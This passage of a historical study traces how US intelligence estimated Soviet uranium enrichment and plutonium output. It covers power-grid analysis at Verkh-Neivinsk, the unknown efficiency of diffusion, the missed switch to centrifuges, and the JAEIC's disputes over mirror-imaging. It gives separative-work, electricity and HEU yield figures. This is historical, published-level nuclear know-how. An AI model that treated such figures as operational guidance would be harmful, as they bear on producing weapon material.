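Satellite photographs soon showed analysts more of the grid. The National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Electric Power in the Ural Region, USSR* (1961) combines them with earlier aerial photographs and information from other sources. It lists the region's power stations and substations and traces the lines between them. It puts the region's generating capacity at about 6,500 megawatts, not counting power sent from the Volga over a long-distance line. Another 3,500 to 4,000 megawatts was planned or under construction.

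The station at Verkhniy Tagil now had 800 megawatts of capacity, with 200 more under construction, and the interpreters judged that it mainly served the diffusion plant. A 234-megawatt station north of Sverdlovsk supplied both the city and the plant. Nizhnyaya Tura had 550 megawatts and sent electricity south on the 220-kilovolt lines that Reeves had traced. The interpreters counted seven substations at Verkh-Neivinsk.

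The three stations had a combined capacity of nearly 1,600 megawatts, but not all of it went to the plant. The stations had other customers, and some generators would have been idle for repairs or in reserve. Photographs could not show how much power each line leaving a station carried, so analysts still needed the kind of network calculation that Reeves had done.

The center was also asked to search the area south of Sverdlovsk for new industry that could explain the large amount of power there. Its interpreters found none in the places they could see. Many of the substations they identified on the grid served electrified railroads, which provided an explanation other than uranium enrichment for some of the demand.

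Elsewhere, the interpreters followed two probable 110-kilovolt lines until cloud hid them near the town of Arti. Existing maps showed nothing there that needed so much electricity, and limited reports suggested a chemical industry. The interpreters had reason to look again, but the lines were not evidence of an atomic plant.

Cloud was the main problem throughout. It hid the whole area between Nizhnyaya Tura and Verkh-Neivinsk on the satellite photographs, including the route of the most important power lines, and Kyshtym was again under heavy overcast. The satellites improved the map of the surrounding grid, but the interpreters still relied on aircraft and ground reports for the diffusion plant's own connections.

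### The missing efficiency figure

In February 1954, before Reeves began this work, the CIA acknowledged in an estimate that the lack of evidence on existing or planned isotope separation capacity was still "one of the most serious gaps" in intelligence on the Soviet program. Analysts thought uranium-235 production had lagged behind plutonium production, but they did not know whether the Soviets had planned this or had run into technical trouble.

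Using an average in place of evidence greatly affected the estimate. One of its example stockpiles included 12 one-megaton uranium weapons at the end of 1953 and 80 by mid-1957.

Bukharin reports that in the May 1965 estimate, NIE 11-2A-65, US analysts considered their figures for the power going into the Soviet diffusion plants reasonably accurate. They had derived these figures from overhead images and analysis of the power grid. But they were very uncertain about the plants' efficiency, and therefore about how much enriched uranium the plants could produce.

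Podvig's reconstruction suggests how much this could matter. If Verkh-Neivinsk used about 900 megawatts and had a capacity of 0.9 million SWU a year at the end of 1957, it needed almost 8,800 kilowatt-hours per SWU. An analyst who assumed 2,500 would have estimated about 16 tonnes of HEU a year, but the reconstructed capacity was enough for only 4.5.

By 1962 the plant's capacity had doubled to about 1.8 million SWU. If the power supply had stayed the same, the plant would have needed about 4,400 kilowatt-hours per SWU. But the supply had probably grown, since more generators were running at Verkhniy Tagil, so the machines may not have improved quite that much.

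These results are rough because they combine a US estimate of power with a much later estimate of capacity. Russian engineers gave a figure for diffusion that points to more efficient machines, about 600,000 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of 90 percent HEU, or close to 3,000 kilowatt-hours per SWU. Either the early plant was much less efficient than that, or Podvig's capacity estimate for 1957 is too low, or some of the 900 megawatts went to something other than enrichment. The efficiency of Soviet diffusion in the late 1950s is still uncertain by a factor of about three.

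The diffusion units at Verkh-Neivinsk also did not share a single efficiency. Four were operating at the end of 1957, and the power lines supplied all of them. The Soviets had opened them at different times with different machines, and engineers then kept improving the equipment. Podvig estimates that the capacity of the largest unit, D-5, rose from 0.65 million SWU a year in 1957 to 1.3 million in 1971.

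### Why distant sensors could not measure it

The efficiency of a diffusion plant depends on details that overhead photographs cannot show. The barriers need very fine pores that do not clog or corrode. The gas pressure has to suit the barriers, and the compressors must move the gas without wasting much power or leaking. The operators also have to arrange the machines to minimize remixing of gas they have already separated.

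Measuring the plant's heat would not have helped either, because almost all of the electricity that enters a diffusion plant becomes heat, whether the barriers work well or badly. Two plants that each use 1,000 megawatts give off nearly the same heat, even if one does four times as much separative work. A thermal image or a count of cooling towers could at best confirm the power figure that analysts already had from the grid. In a plutonium reactor, by contrast, heat is a direct guide to production.

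The product was no easier to observe. A year's output of 17 tonnes of uranium metal would occupy less than one cubic meter and could leave the site in a few well-shielded shipments. The natural uranium feed would be much bulkier, about 3,700 tonnes a year at a tails assay of 0.3 percent. But an analyst would have to distinguish it from other rail freight, and would still need the tails assay to calculate how much HEU it yielded.

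Traces of uranium outside a plant could show that it was enriching uranium, as those on the fur hat from Tomsk had, but not how much it produced. Enrichment plants also released nothing like krypton-85 in a fixed proportion to their output.

Bukharin concludes that a reliable efficiency figure would have required detailed knowledge of Soviet diffusion technology and plant operations, which could not be collected from a distance. Someone inside the plant would have had to provide operating records, or at least describe the machines. The German returnees knew a good deal about early barriers, but they had left this work years before the large units opened.

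Analysts could use a plant's power supply to estimate its maximum output. If they assumed that Soviet diffusion machines were no better than the best American ones, a plant using 1,000 megawatts could do at most about 3.5 million SWU a year. Its actual output might be a quarter of that. *The Soviet Nuclear Program* cites a US estimate of 76 tonnes of weapon-grade uranium-235 by mid-1961, which was open to the same kind of error.

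Even as an upper limit, an estimate based on electric power was valid only for diffusion plants. Bukharin (2004) reports in *Understanding Russia's Uranium Enrichment Complex* that after the Soviet plants finished switching to centrifuges, they used about a tenth as much electricity as before and had two to three times the capacity.

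## The undetected change from diffusion to centrifuges

US intelligence agencies failed to detect the Soviet change from diffusion to gas centrifuges when it began. Analysts knew early on that Soviet laboratories had worked on centrifuges, and American engineers were testing the Soviet design by 1959. The Soviet Union opened a pilot centrifuge plant in 1957, a year before Charles Reeves started work on the *Ogonëk* photograph. By 1993, the four big enrichment plants, which then belonged to Russia, had all stopped using diffusion.

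### Gernot Zippe and the Soviet design

In 1941 the US bomb project gave nearly four times as much money to centrifuges as to gaseous diffusion. Wellerstein (2012), in *Zippe's Centrifuges*, explains that Jesse Beams, the University of Virginia physicist who led the centrifuge effort, never got the machines to work well enough, and the project dropped them in 1944. Diffusion worked, so the United States had little interest in centrifuges after the war.

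Max Steenbeck's group on the Black Sea solved Beams's problems with three fairly simple changes. They balanced the rotor on the tip of a needle, so there was almost no friction. They used loose bearings, which let the rotor spin around its own center of mass instead of shaking. They turned it with electromagnetic fields, as in an electric motor. Wellerstein credits these ideas to Steenbeck and the Austrian engineer Gernot Zippe. Bukharin instead credits Russian experts with the critical breakthrough in early 1952, a short rotor that spins below the speed at which vibrations become destructive.

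The CIA heard about this work before Zippe came home. *The Development of an Ultra-Centrifuge at the Nuclear Institute* (CIA, 1955) describes how Manfred von Ardenne's institute built its centrifuges and who worked on them.

Zippe left the Soviet Union in 1956 and joined the German company Degussa. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology*, he realized at a conference in 1957 how advanced the Soviet design was, and then patented it. In 1958 and 1959 he worked at Beams's university, showing the Americans how to build it. His progress reports, which included diagrams and photographs, were apparently unclassified. The US government tried to make the technology secret again in 1960, but by then European engineers had it too.

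Nikolai Sinev, the chief Soviet centrifuge designer in the 1950s, considered Zippe's patents plagiarism. In a passage that Bukharin quotes, Sinev recalls that Soviet atomic managers decided to keep quiet because any reaction would have suggested that they were working on a new enrichment method. They preferred to let foreigners think the Soviet Union "continued using the inefficient gaseous diffusion method". Because of this silence, the Soviet Union could not patent its centrifuge abroad, and another participant in the program complained bitterly about the damage to morale and the economic cost.

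Zippe could tell the Americans how the machine worked, but he had left before the pilot plant opened and couldn't tell them how many the Soviets would build. His machine also looked too small to be useful to a superpower. The version he built in Virginia was about 30 centimeters long and produced less than half an SWU a year, so matching the 1957 capacity of the diffusion plant at Verkh-Neivinsk would have taken about two million of them.

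The Soviets were willing to build on that scale. Bukharin explains that they chose short centrifuges because they thought their factories were best at making large numbers of simple, reliable machines.

### How the plants changed over

In October 1955 the Soviet government ordered a pilot plant of 2,435 centrifuges at Verkh-Neivinsk. Podvig puts its capacity at 1,500 SWU a year, or about 0.6 SWU per machine. That was enough to produce about 7 kilograms of HEU a year, so the plant was useful mainly for testing whether the centrifuges would keep running.

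In August 1960 the Soviet government ordered a full-scale centrifuge plant on the same site. Bukharin writes that it started up in three phases from 1962 to 1964, but Podvig, writing later, dates them to 1964 to 1966. Podvig estimates that the plant added about 0.72 million SWU a year, increasing the site's capacity by about 40 percent.

The table follows Podvig except where it gives both dates.

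| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 1957 | Pilot plant opens at Verkh-Neivinsk |
| 1962–64 (Bukharin) or 1964–66 (Podvig) | First full-scale centrifuge plant opens there in three phases |
| June 1964 | First centrifuges start at Krasnoyarsk-45 |
| 1967 | Verkh-Neivinsk begins replacing diffusion machines with centrifuges |
| 1973 | Tomsk begins replacing its diffusion machines |
| 1976 | Krasnoyarsk-45 begins replacing its diffusion machines |
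| 1990 | Angarsk begins installing centrifuges |
| 1993 | Last diffusion machines out of service |

Angarsk came last apparently because it is in an earthquake zone, and Soviet engineers did not have a centrifuge that could withstand earthquakes until the late 1980s.

### The estimates of 1964 and 1969

The CIA's *The Soviet Atomic Energy Program* (1964), a National Intelligence Estimate, argued that "significant U-235 production by the ultracentrifuge and other methods is unlikely" given the size of the Soviet diffusion complex.

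They were right that the complex was large, and it was still growing. Krasnoyarsk-45 had opened less than two years earlier with diffusion machines, and the Soviets kept adding more of them until 1970. The first centrifuges started up in another building there in June 1964, at about the time the estimate came out. Centrifuges were much better, but continuing to add diffusion machines made sense because planners needed enriched uranium immediately and did not yet know how long centrifuges would last.

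The 1964 judgment was roughly right about production at the time. By Podvig's figures, diffusion machines at the three older plants could do about 4.4 million SWU a year. Even if the whole 0.72-million-SWU centrifuge plant was already running, as Bukharin's dates allow, centrifuges made up at most about 14 percent of Soviet capacity. If Podvig's dates are right, the share was much smaller. The analysts went wrong by treating the existing machines as a guide to what the Soviets would install next.

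Other specialists working for the US government took centrifuges seriously as a route to the bomb for smaller countries. A few months before the estimate, three specialists at the Oak Ridge diffusion plant tried in *Nth Power Evaluation* to relate a country's industrial capability to its chances of making a weapon with a centrifuge plant, openly or in secret (Levin, Powers and Von Halle 1964). An analyst could share their concern and still doubt that the Soviets used centrifuges, because a new nuclear power would need only a small plant and had no diffusion complex to fall back on.

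By 1969 the same doubt was much harder to justify. An archive's summary of *Soviet Nuclear Program*, a Top Secret document from that September, mentions Soviet centrifuge experiments but describes this as speculative. By then Verkh-Neivinsk had been replacing diffusion machines with centrifuges for about two years. In 1971 its centrifuges could do 4.88 million SWU a year, more than all the diffusion machines at the three older plants could do in 1964.

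Analysts at RAND, a research organization working for the Defense Department, made the same mistake about the world as a whole. That December, Gilinsky and Hoehn (1969) wrote in *The Military Significance of Small Uranium Enrichment Facilities Fed with Low-Enrichment Uranium* that every enrichment plant beyond the experimental stage used gaseous diffusion. They worried about centrifuges mainly because of a planned British, Dutch and German project and the small plants that other countries might buy.

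### Why photographs did not show it

The Soviets put many of the centrifuges inside buildings that US analysts had already identified as diffusion plants. The pilot centrifuge plant went into the building that had housed D-1, the first diffusion plant, which the Soviets had dismantled. Starting in 1967, they filled that building at Verkh-Neivinsk and the one that had held the D-4 diffusion unit with newer centrifuges. Each building had about 60,000 square meters of floor space. The original diffusion machines in the two buildings had a combined capacity of about 0.11 million SWU a year, and the centrifuges had a capacity of more than 2 million.

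Part of this increase came from stacking centrifuges. Bukharin notes that the first full-scale plant had them in several layers, and that Soviet engineers later used the same arrangement to fit very large numbers into the old diffusion halls. The roofs of those halls would look the same in satellite photographs before and after the change.

Some of the new capacity needed new buildings, including two more centrifuge plants running at Verkh-Neivinsk by 1971. Photo interpreters could see such construction, but they could easily mistake a new hall at a known diffusion complex for more diffusion capacity. At Krasnoyarsk-45, the building that held the first centrifuges was officially a "chemical purification plant".

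### Why electric power did not show it

In September 1989 Alexander Chernov, a senior official of the Soviet uranium export agency, said that centrifuges used 20 to 30 times less electricity than diffusion, according to *Soviet centrifuge enrichment*, an article in a uranium trade journal. This fits Bukharin's figures for the whole complex.

Russian engineers' figure for diffusion works out at about 3,000 kilowatt-hours per SWU, so Chernov's ratio implies 100 to 150 for centrifuges. A supply of 1,000 megawatts for a year could then produce very different amounts of HEU:

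| Process | Electricity per SWU | Separative work in a year | HEU at 200 SWU per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | 3,000 kilowatt-hours | 2.9 million SWU | 15 tonnes |
| Centrifuges, 20 times less electricity | 150 kilowatt-hours | 58 million SWU | 290 tonnes |
| Centrifuges, 30 times less electricity | 100 kilowatt-hours | 88 million SWU | 440 tonnes |

No Soviet plant came close to the figures in the last two rows. All four plants together had a capacity of about 20 million SWU a year in the late 1980s, and centrifuges could do that much work on 230 to 340 megawatts. Verkh-Neivinsk alone had been using about 900 megawatts in the late 1950s. The number of centrifuges, rather than the supply of electricity, now limited how much uranium the Soviets could enrich. To estimate that number, an analyst would have had to watch the centrifuge factories, which were in cities such as Vladimir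 and Kovrov, far from the enrichment plants.

Reeves's method could hardly have detected the first full-scale centrifuge plant. At 120 kilowatt-hours per SWU, the plant needed about 10 megawatts, while his estimate for the site was 1,000 megawatts, plus or minus 150. Early centrifuges may have been less efficient, but even if they used five times as much power, the plant would have needed only 50 megawatts, well within his margin of error.

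As the Soviets replaced more diffusion machines with centrifuges, an analyst who still assumed diffusion would have been increasingly wrong. The next table uses Podvig's capacity figures for Verkh-Neivinsk, with electricity use calculated at 3,000 kilowatt-hours per SWU for diffusion and 120 for centrifuges. It assumes that all the diffusion machines there were gone by 1979.

| Year | Reconstructed capacity | Electricity needed | Capacity an analyst would infer |
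|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 1.8 million SWU a year | 620 megawatts | 1.8 million SWU a year |
| 1966 | 2.5 million | 630 megawatts | 1.8 million |
| 1971 | 6.2 million | 510 megawatts | 1.5 million |
| 1979 | 9.5 million | 130 megawatts | 0.4 million |

Between 1962 and 1971 the plant's capacity more than tripled while its calculated power use fell by about 17 percent. That fall is barely larger than the margin of error in Reeves's estimate, so even a careful analyst could have missed it. The drop by 1979 was too big to miss, but someone who believed the plant still used diffusion would have taken it for a deep cut in production. Such a cut would have been plausible because the Soviet need for new weapon uranium had begun to decline in the mid-1960s.

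Estimating separative work from electricity use depends on the two rising and falling together, and at Verkh-Neivinsk they had started to move in opposite directions. More precise measurements of the power supply would not have helped, because analysts needed to know which machines were inside the buildings.

### When US agencies recognized the change

Declassified records and published histories do not establish when US agencies first recognized that the Soviets were using centrifuges on an industrial scale. The 1969 document suggests that they had not recognized this by September of that year. The latest plausible date is twenty years later, when Chernov said publicly that centrifuges formed "a major part" of Soviet capacity.

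The agencies may well have worked out the switch to centrifuges earlier in that period. The article that quotes Chernov mentions much speculation in the West about Soviet enrichment technology. Sinev wrote that the Soviets concealed their industrial use of centrifuges for more than 30 years, but their silence does not show that the concealment worked for that long.

Soviet enrichment exports were one clue to the change. In 1968 the Soviet government announced that it would enrich uranium for foreign customers, and it signed its first contract, with France, in 1971. According to Bukharin, it made the offer because the military needed less new HEU and centrifuges kept adding capacity. According to the 1977 NZPA news report *Soviets' $200M nuclear business*, State Department official Joseph Nye told a Senate subcommittee that two-thirds of the uranium fueling Western Europe's nuclear power plants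 passed through Soviet enrichment plants.

US officials therefore knew that the Soviet Union had a lot of spare capacity, but they could explain it without centrifuges, because a large diffusion complex built for weapons would also have had spare capacity once the military needed less uranium. Low prices were also weak evidence of centrifuges, because the Soviet state could sell below cost to earn foreign currency.

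### How much the miss mattered

Missing the change to centrifuges mattered very little in the early 1960s, because analysts expected too much from diffusion. According to a US estimate from about 1961, summarized in *The Soviet Nuclear Program*, the Soviet total of weapon-grade uranium-235 would grow from 76 tonnes in mid-1961 to about 285 tonnes in mid-1966. That is almost 42 tonnes a year, which would take about 8.4 million SWU. Podvig's figures for the four plants add up to only 5 to 6 million SWU a year in 1964, even with centrifuges included.

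Any estimate of Soviet enriched uranium production over the whole Cold War had to include centrifuges. Podvig estimates that Soviet plants produced about 400 million SWU through 1987, with about 280 million (70 percent) coming from centrifuges and 120 million from diffusion. If all the diffusion work had gone into weapon-grade uranium, it would have made about 570 tonnes, less than half of the 1,250 tonnes in Podvig's reconstruction.

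Analysts who counted only diffusion would eventually have reached a contradiction. Reactor fuel and exports took about 136 million SWU, more than the diffusion machines had produced in total, which would have left nothing for weapons. But most of that demand came after the early 1970s, so analysts could not have used it to detect the change as it was getting under way.

The size of the error in the official estimates therefore depends mostly on what the agencies believed in the 1970s and 1980s. If centrifuge capacity grew steadily between the dates Podvig gives, centrifuges had done only about 20 million of their 280 million SWU by the end of 1971. Analysts who recognized the change in the early 1970s could have counted more than 90 percent of the centrifuges' work correctly. If the agencies recognized it only in the 1980s, they would have had to revise more than a decade of production figures.

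## The joint committee, its disagreements and mirror-imaging

Different groups of analysts worked on ore, reactors, krypton-85 and electric power, and their results often conflicted. The Joint Atomic Energy Intelligence Committee (JAEIC) had to combine them into one estimate that all US intelligence agencies could accept. Review by several agencies could expose a mistake, unless they all shared the assumption behind it. Critics have often accused US analysts of one such assumption, mirror-imaging, which means expecting another country to make the same technical choices as one's own.

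### Who sat on the committee

Before the first Soviet test, the CIA wrote the nuclear estimates and asked other agencies to agree to them. The intelligence offices of the State Department, the Army and the Air Force agreed to the July 1948 memo to the President, and so did the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the US weapons program.

The JAEIC began as a working group on 21 November 1949, twelve weeks after the test, and became permanent in August 1952. A memo in CIA files lists its members in December 1955. The CIA provided the chairman, Herbert Scoville, who also headed its scientific intelligence office. The other members came from the State Department, the AEC, the Army, the Navy, the Air Force, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Office of the Secretary of Defense. The FBI took part only when a subject concerned it.

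The chairman did not have to be a weapons specialist. In October 1975 the agency that had taken over the AEC's weapons work nominated Ray Chapman for the post. In its letter, in the CIA's *Following Committee Membership Effective as of 5 January 1976* (1976), the agency recommended its nominee as an organizer who understood the technical, economic and political sides of the subject, while acknowledging that Chapman was not an expert in nuclear weapon technology.

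### How the committee wrote an estimate

The JAEIC produced an estimate of the Soviet program every six months at first, and once a year by 1958. Its members pooled their agencies' evidence and agreed on a draft. The draft went to the heads of the intelligence agencies, who met as the Intelligence Advisory Committee and later as the United States Intelligence Board. They often approved it without meeting. In July 1951, for example, they had six days to reply to a memo, and the secretary planned no discussion unless someone asked for one.

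The committee also helped decide what evidence to collect. Scoville told the CIA director in April 1958 that the agencies had been dissatisfied with what they learned at the 1955 Geneva conference on atomic energy. He wanted the JAEIC to coordinate their work at the next one, in time for that year's estimate. The AEC's member, Charles Reichardt, agreed only after "exhaustive argument", because he thought the group should report directly to the agency heads. The Soviets showed their film of the Siberian reactor at the 1958 conference.

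Few people saw the finished estimates. When CIA director Walter Bedell Smith sent out the *Semi-Annual Estimate of the Status of the Soviet Atomic Energy Program* (1951), each office got a single numbered copy. Smith asked one recipient to share it with two officials who would not get their own. The restricted circulation protected the sources, but it also left very few people able to question the assumptions.

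Outside scientists were the main exception. A group of consultants worked with the JAEIC on the February 1954 estimate and agreed with its conclusions. TIME's *The Grimmest Meeting* describes a later estimate of more than 50 recent Soviet tests. The estimate relied mainly on a report by a panel under the physicist Hans Bethe. The panel used fallout samples, seismic records and measurements of heat, sound and light. The CIA, the AEC and the Pentagon's intelligence units then added their own findings.

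Bethe had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, the wartime US bomb laboratory. Scientists with that background could tell whether a Soviet design was physically plausible. They were probably worse at spotting an assumption that Soviet engineers would work as Americans did, since most of what they knew about making bombs came from the American program.

The committee gave a range when it had some evidence, but used an average for uranium-235, for which it had hardly any. In 1954, it estimated total Soviet reactor power at 900 to 1,200 megawatts from early 1952 to the end of 1953, rising to between 2,100 and 2,400 megawatts in 1957. The first range extends 14 percent either side of its midpoint and the second only 7 percent, although the second is a forecast for more than three years ahead. A forecast should be less certain than an estimate of the recent past, so at least one of these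 ranges was probably too narrow.

### How members recorded dissent

A committee member who disagreed with an estimate could express reservations or write a minority report. In early July 1951 the Air Force member expressed reservations about the latest estimate, and the Navy member submitted a minority report. On 19 July the CIA director told the committee to reconsider, and four days later it had a revised version that every member accepted. The memos do not show what the members disagreed about, so it is unclear whether the committee improved the estimate or just found wording that everyone could sign.

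That January, the Army and Navy intelligence chiefs objected to the wording of one paragraph in a summary because of its technical implications, even though the JAEIC's members agreed on the ideas. The secretary had to recall the summary and send out a new one.

By 1961 the agencies printed some of their disagreements in full. The contents page of NIE 11-8-61, a CIA estimate of Soviet long-range attack forces, lists separate positions on the missile program for the State Department, the Army and Navy together, and the Air Force.

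NIE 11-2-61, that year's estimate of the Soviet atomic program, also left a disagreement unresolved. *The Soviet Nuclear Program*, which appears to summarize the estimate, reports that the available evidence led to different figures for plutonium equivalent. It does not attribute the figures to particular agencies or describe the evidence behind each one.

The methods could easily have produced different figures even if no agency favored a high or low one. The study of the Geneva film had already produced two very different figures for each of the new Tomsk reactors. A count of the identified reactors would also have missed the one running at Krasnoyarsk-26 since 1958. At 700 megawatts, and with the usual slow start for a new reactor, it would have made about 400 kilograms of plutonium in three years. Estimates based on krypton-85 measurements would have included this plutonium once the Soviets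 had reprocessed the fuel.

The agencies also specialized in different evidence, and each may have trusted the kind it knew best. An Air Force office was responsible for detecting foreign nuclear activity from air samples, the CIA had led the study of the Geneva film, and the AEC knew how the American reactors at Hanford behaved.

### How to recognize mirror-imaging

US analysts who had never seen a Soviet machine had to start from some other machine, usually an American one. This use of American experience became mirror-imaging if they assumed that the Soviets must have made the same choice as the Americans, without considering the alternatives or despite evidence for one of them.

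Similar mistakes can also occur because analysts lack a fact that would have corrected the estimate, or because an agency prefers an answer that supports its budget or responsibilities. One way to distinguish these causes is to ask what would have fixed the error. If a single missing date would have been enough, the main problem was a lack of data.

### Forecasting the first Soviet bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. The table shows what analysts had predicted, mostly as Steury reports it.

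| Date of forecast | Predicted date of the first bomb |
|---|---|
| October 1946 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| June 1947 | January 1950 at the earliest |
| December 1947 | Almost certainly not before 1951, and probably not before 1953 |
| July 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |
| July 1948 (British) | January 1951 |
| 24 August 1949 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |

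In the July 1948 memo, the CIA gave mid-1950 as the earliest "remotely possible" date for a Soviet bomb, which was about ten months too late. Its most probable date was almost four years too late. The analysts repeated both dates five days before the first Soviet test.

They said in the memo that they had to rely on American, British and Canadian experience to project their information into the future. This sounds like mirror-imaging, and War on the Rocks makes that charge against a similar forecast by Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime US bomb project. Groves pointed out that the diffusion plant at Oak Ridge had needed 12,000 construction drawings and the drawings for the rest of the site would cover about 500 acres.

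The charge fits Groves's argument well. The Soviets did not have to duplicate Oak Ridge before they could explode a bomb, because their first bomb used plutonium. Their first diffusion plant did not begin production until November 1949, after the test.

Mirror-imaging fits the CIA's forecasts less well, because the American timeline was almost exactly right for the Soviet program. The United States took 31 months to get from its first chain reaction to its first test, and the Soviet Union took 32. Steury argues, however, that American experience was not a valid timeline, because the Soviets had help from published information, spies and German scientists and knew that a bomb would work.

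The forecast of January 1950 was wrong because the analysts, lacking data, counted from June 1947, about six months after the first Soviet research reactor had started. The close match between the Soviet and American timelines may have been partly luck, since the Soviets had poorer ore but also had American secrets.

The forecast of mid-1953 had a different cause. The analysts were now allowing six years from June 1947, more than twice as long as the United States had needed, mainly because they expected a shortage of uranium to slow the Soviets. They also thought that Western export controls had left Soviet atomic plants short of equipment, and they had heard that the "highest Soviet authority" was disturbed by the lack of progress in the summer of 1947. As late as 1950, they did not believe that spying on the US bomb project had helped the Soviets.

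The uranium shortage is the part of this forecast that looks most like mirror-imaging. The United States had access to very rich ore, some of it at least 50 percent uranium, while the Soviets often had to use ore with only 1 or 2 percent. Analysts may have used American standards to judge how much poor ore the Soviet government would be willing to mine. But they also gave too little weight to the calcium shipments from Bitterfeld, which were evidence against their ore estimate.

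The scientists' preference for geological data over agents' reports is only one explanation for that decision. Lowenhaupt blamed hubris. Steury also notes that the CIA office responsible for the forecasts wrote about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949, none of them devoted to the Soviet atomic program. These explanations could all be true even if analysts did not assume that the Soviets would copy American choices.

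Agreement among the agencies did little to guard against error, because the others had no better information about Soviet ore. The British forecast also relied mainly on uranium supply. It was closer than the mid-1953 estimate but still 16 months late.

The government had not relied only on the forecasts. According to the National Security Archive, officials such as AEC commissioner Lewis Strauss wanted a way to detect Soviet tests to avoid an "atomic Pearl Harbor". An interim detection network was operating routinely by the spring of 1949.

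### Heavy water and graphite

A reactor that uses natural uranium needs a moderator, such as graphite or heavy water, to slow neutrons so that they are more likely to split uranium-235. The first Soviet production reactor used graphite, but in 1951 the CIA's scientific intelligence office wrote a Top Secret working paper on how much heavy water the Soviets could have produced between 1940 and 1948.

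The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* partly attributes the failed forecast to this. It argues that the CIA knew the Soviets could make heavy water on a large scale but was unaware that they had chosen graphite for their plutonium reactor. Kurchatov had told Stalin in 1946 that graphite would be quicker.

Mirror-imaging cannot explain this mistake. The American plutonium reactors at Hanford also used graphite, so analysts who expected the Soviets to copy the United States would have expected graphite. In mid-1949 the analysts assumed that the Soviets had either one graphite reactor or a heavy-water reactor, so they were "unaware" only in the sense that they did not know which.

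Analysts paid so much attention to heavy water because they had evidence about it. Lowenhaupt writes that German scientists had come close to a chain reaction in a heavy-water reactor by the end of the war, and one of the German groups in the Soviet Union was working on heavy water in Moscow. In the fall of 1949, a returning prisoner also told American interrogators about a heavily guarded plant at Chirchik, near Tashkent. The prisoner had heard that it was an atomic energy plant, but it made heavy water. Analysts had nothing comparable about the graphite reactor in the Urals, because their data came mainly from the parts of the program that Germans and prisoners could see.

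Confusing the two reactor types would also have caused only a small error in a plutonium estimate based on reactor power. The two types make similar amounts of plutonium per unit of heat, as their similar krypton-85 figures indicate. The type mattered more when analysts based their estimates on uranium supply, because a heavy-water reactor needs much less uranium to start.

The research on heavy water later proved useful in a 1958 study, in which CIA analysts estimated that the two Soviet heavy-water plants could together make about 100 tons a year. A Soviet journal had reported that an average heavy-water power station needed 100 to 250 tons. The analysts concluded that the Soviets were not planning any large heavy-water power stations soon. They based this conclusion on Soviet figures and did not assume that the Soviets would make the same choice as the Americans.

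### American figures as a starting point

In the CIA estimate of February 1954, JAEIC members wrote that Soviet practices differed from American, British and Canadian ones in "a number of instances". They acknowledged that spies, German scientists and Western publications had helped the Soviets a great deal, but they thought Soviet scientists had also done very competent research of their own.

Even before that, in 1949, analysts had departed from American practice by assuming that the Soviets would get twice as much plutonium from each tonne of uranium as Americans did. This was a guess. Avoiding mirror-imaging does not by itself make an estimate more reliable, because an analyst who replaces an American figure still needs a reason to choose another one.

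American figures worked best when analysts could check them against Soviet evidence, as Frank McKeon did with the spacing of the fuel rods at Tomsk. If the spacing had been very different, McKeon would have known that the design was unfamiliar.

Analysts had no such check on the efficiency of Soviet diffusion plants. American plants were a reasonable starting point, but figures from them were not measurements of Soviet plants, and in the 1965 estimate analysts rightly treated Soviet efficiency as very uncertain. Their 1964 judgment on centrifuges is more likely to be an example of mirror-imaging, although they also lacked evidence from inside the plants.

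### Agency interests

Estimates of Soviet missiles show what institutional interest can look like. According to the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), the agencies had disagreed a year earlier about how many intercontinental missiles the Soviets would have on launchers:

| Agency | Mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |
| CIA | 150 | 400 |
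| Air Force | 200 | 700 |

The Air Force ran the US bombers and land-based intercontinental missiles, so it had the most to gain from a high estimate. The Army and Navy competed with it for money and gave the lowest figures. The figures fall in the order one would expect if budgets had influenced them, though this does not prove that anyone was dishonest.

There is less evidence of this for plutonium and HEU. The declassified parts of the JAEIC's files from 1950 to 1958 do not show any agency consistently arguing for higher or lower production. In their summary of the CIA's early history in *Watching the Bear*, Haines and Leggett offer a possible reason. The armed services doubted that civilians could understand military intelligence and tried to keep it for themselves, but they left scientific analysis to the CIA. Estimating a reactor's output was scientific work, while predicting what the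 Soviets would do with the resulting warheads was much closer to military intelligence and caused sharper arguments.

In 1955 a memo prepared for the CIA director warned that military members might try to keep the JAEIC out of questions about how armed forces would use nuclear weapons. Three years later the agencies were still arguing about its responsibilities. The CIA's *Production of Atomic Energy Intelligence* (1958), a directive setting out the committee's duties, includes their objections. The CIA, the AEC and the State Department wanted those duties to cover the stockpiling of foreign nuclear weapons. The Joint Staff and the Air Force objected, and the Army and Navy reserved their positions. The agencies also disagreed about who should choose the chairman.

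In the summer of 1957, a working group tried to expand that year's estimate with a section on how the Soviets might divide their warheads among missions and delivery systems. The State Department, the Air Force and the CIA supported the section. The AEC and the Joint Staff's intelligence group preferred a more limited version but would accept the full one. The Army and Navy wanted no such section, or at most the limited version.

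The Army and Navy may have been protecting their interests, because an estimate that assigned most Soviet warheads to long-range bombers and missiles would have strengthened the Air Force's case for funding. But they also had a good technical argument, since the JAEIC itself had found no clear evidence in 1954 of which types of warhead the Soviets would stockpile, or how many of each. The working group stopped work in October 1957 because the estimates of Soviet weapons and delivery systems were about to change. In December Scoville and the CIA's Board of National Estimates asked it to try again with a draft that showed the different views.

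## From tonnes of material to numbers of warheads

The 1957 argument over how the Soviets might divide their warheads started from a total that analysts had to calculate. They had some evidence of how much plutonium and HEU the Soviet plants produced, but far less for the rest of the calculation:

warheads = (material produced − losses − material in process − reserves) ÷ material per warhead

Losses include the material that ends up in waste when workers purify and machine the metal. Material in process is whatever is moving through the plants at a given time, including metal from old warheads. According to *Making the Russian Bomb* (Cochran, Norris and Bukharin, 1995), Soviet warheads lasted about eight to ten years before the assembly plants dismantled and recycled them. To keep the stockpile constant, the plants had to replace 10 to 12.5 percent of it every year. If the material took six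 months to come back in a new warhead, about 5 or 6 percent of it was out of use at any time.

An analyst can hardly calculate reserves, because they depend on what a government chooses to keep. In the table's invented example, a country has separated 100 tonnes of plutonium, of which 10 tonnes are lost or in process.

| Plutonium per warhead | Warheads with 10 tonnes in reserve | Warheads with 30 tonnes in reserve |
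|---|---|---|
| 3 kg | 26,700 | 20,000 |
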